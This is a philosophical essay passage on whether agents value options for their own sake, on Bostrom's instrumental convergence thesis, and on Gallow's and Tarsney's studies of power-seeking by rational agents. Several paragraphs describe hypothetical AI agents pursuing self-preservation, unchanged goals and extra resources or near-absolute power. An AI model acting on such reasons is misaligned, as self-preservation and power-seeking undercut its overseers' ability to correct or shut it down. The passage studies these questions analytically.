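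By the dependence test, an agent that seeks only its own empowerment values options terminally, although it may seem to value only means because it has no use in mind for them. Its builders have given it a ranking of situations, in which the open floor scores 3.70 and the corner 2.58, and it acts on that ranking for no further reason. If it learned that it would never use any of its options, it would go on seeking them exactly as before.

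The woman who preferred cash to a theatre voucher wanted to keep her options open only until Saturday. An agent that seeks only empowerment would always rather keep its options open than give them up. It would never enter a delightful room with no way out, just as Simmel's miser never spends his money. The agent is also indifferent to what its options are, so it values a choice among 13 brands of toothpaste at 3.70 bits and a choice between living and dying at 1 bit.

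One might give the agent empowerment only as a tie-breaker, so that it seeks options when all else is equal. This could be a sensible rule of thumb for an agent with other goals, but if it has none, all else is always equal and the tie-breaker decides everything it does. Unlike the mind that took the top item on a list, this agent would seek out the open floor however one arranged its choices, so it would be hard to say what a terminal value could add.

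### Useful for almost anything

An agent with no particular interest in options may still need them to get what it does want. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Hutcheson had made a similar point about wealth and power.

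An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to stay in existence and to acquire more computers, because both would let it calculate more digits. A more modest goal may not remove these reasons. An agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would go on checking if it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing it cared about.

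Stephen Omohundro, who made the same argument earlier, called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge. Most people have a good reason to file a tax return, since it saves them trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

He also qualifies the thesis. An agent may not find extra resources worth the effort of getting them, and if it arrives late, its rivals may already hold everything within reach. Intelligence also uses resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain. Whether a means is worth having therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as its goals.

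J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were drawn at random. He found that such an agent tends to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and a second leads to a choice between two others. If an agent's utilities for the three outcomes are independent random numbers, each outcome has a one in three chance of being its favourite, so two-thirds of such agents will pick the second door.

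He also found a tendency to leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D. If each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, which is less likely than a single number to be very high. The coin toss is the best option 29 per cent of the time, while A and B are each best 35 per cent of the time.

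Gallow's third result supported Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their desires. But he found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or staying in existence. An agent with completely random utilities is, after all, as likely to favour a world in which it no longer exists as one in which it does. People do not give machines goals at random, however, and most of the goals they give probably take some time and materials to achieve.

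Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it always helps us much in predicting what an agent will do. Without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. If one door leads to a choice between tea and coffee, and another to a choice among tea, coffee and wine, the second offers everything the first does and more. But if the second door leads to wine or beer, which door is better depends on what the agent likes to drink. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal.

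All of this concerns agents that want something. Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of achieving its goal with the resources it has and a 0.8 chance with more. If achieving the goal is worth u to it, then

value of the extra resources = (0.8 − 0.3) × u = 0.5 × u

The extra resources are worth 5 to an agent for which u is 10, 500 to one for which u is 1,000, and nothing to one for which u is 0. Even if a thousand other agents with different goals all wanted the resources, that would give an agent with no goals no reason to want them, just as a hotel guest who isn't going anywhere has no use for the map that every other guest asks for. A goalless mind facing Gallow's two doors would know that two-thirds of random agents would take the door with the choice behind it, but it would still have no preference between the doors.

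Even if the mind expects to have goals by next year and works out that a store of fuel would then be useful, it, like the student saving for his fifties, has a reason to prepare only if it already cares about its later wants. In Bostrom's example, a couple who don't much like children decide to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They do this because of ends they already have, such as wanting to be the kind of people who care about someone else, whereas the goalless mind has no ends yet.
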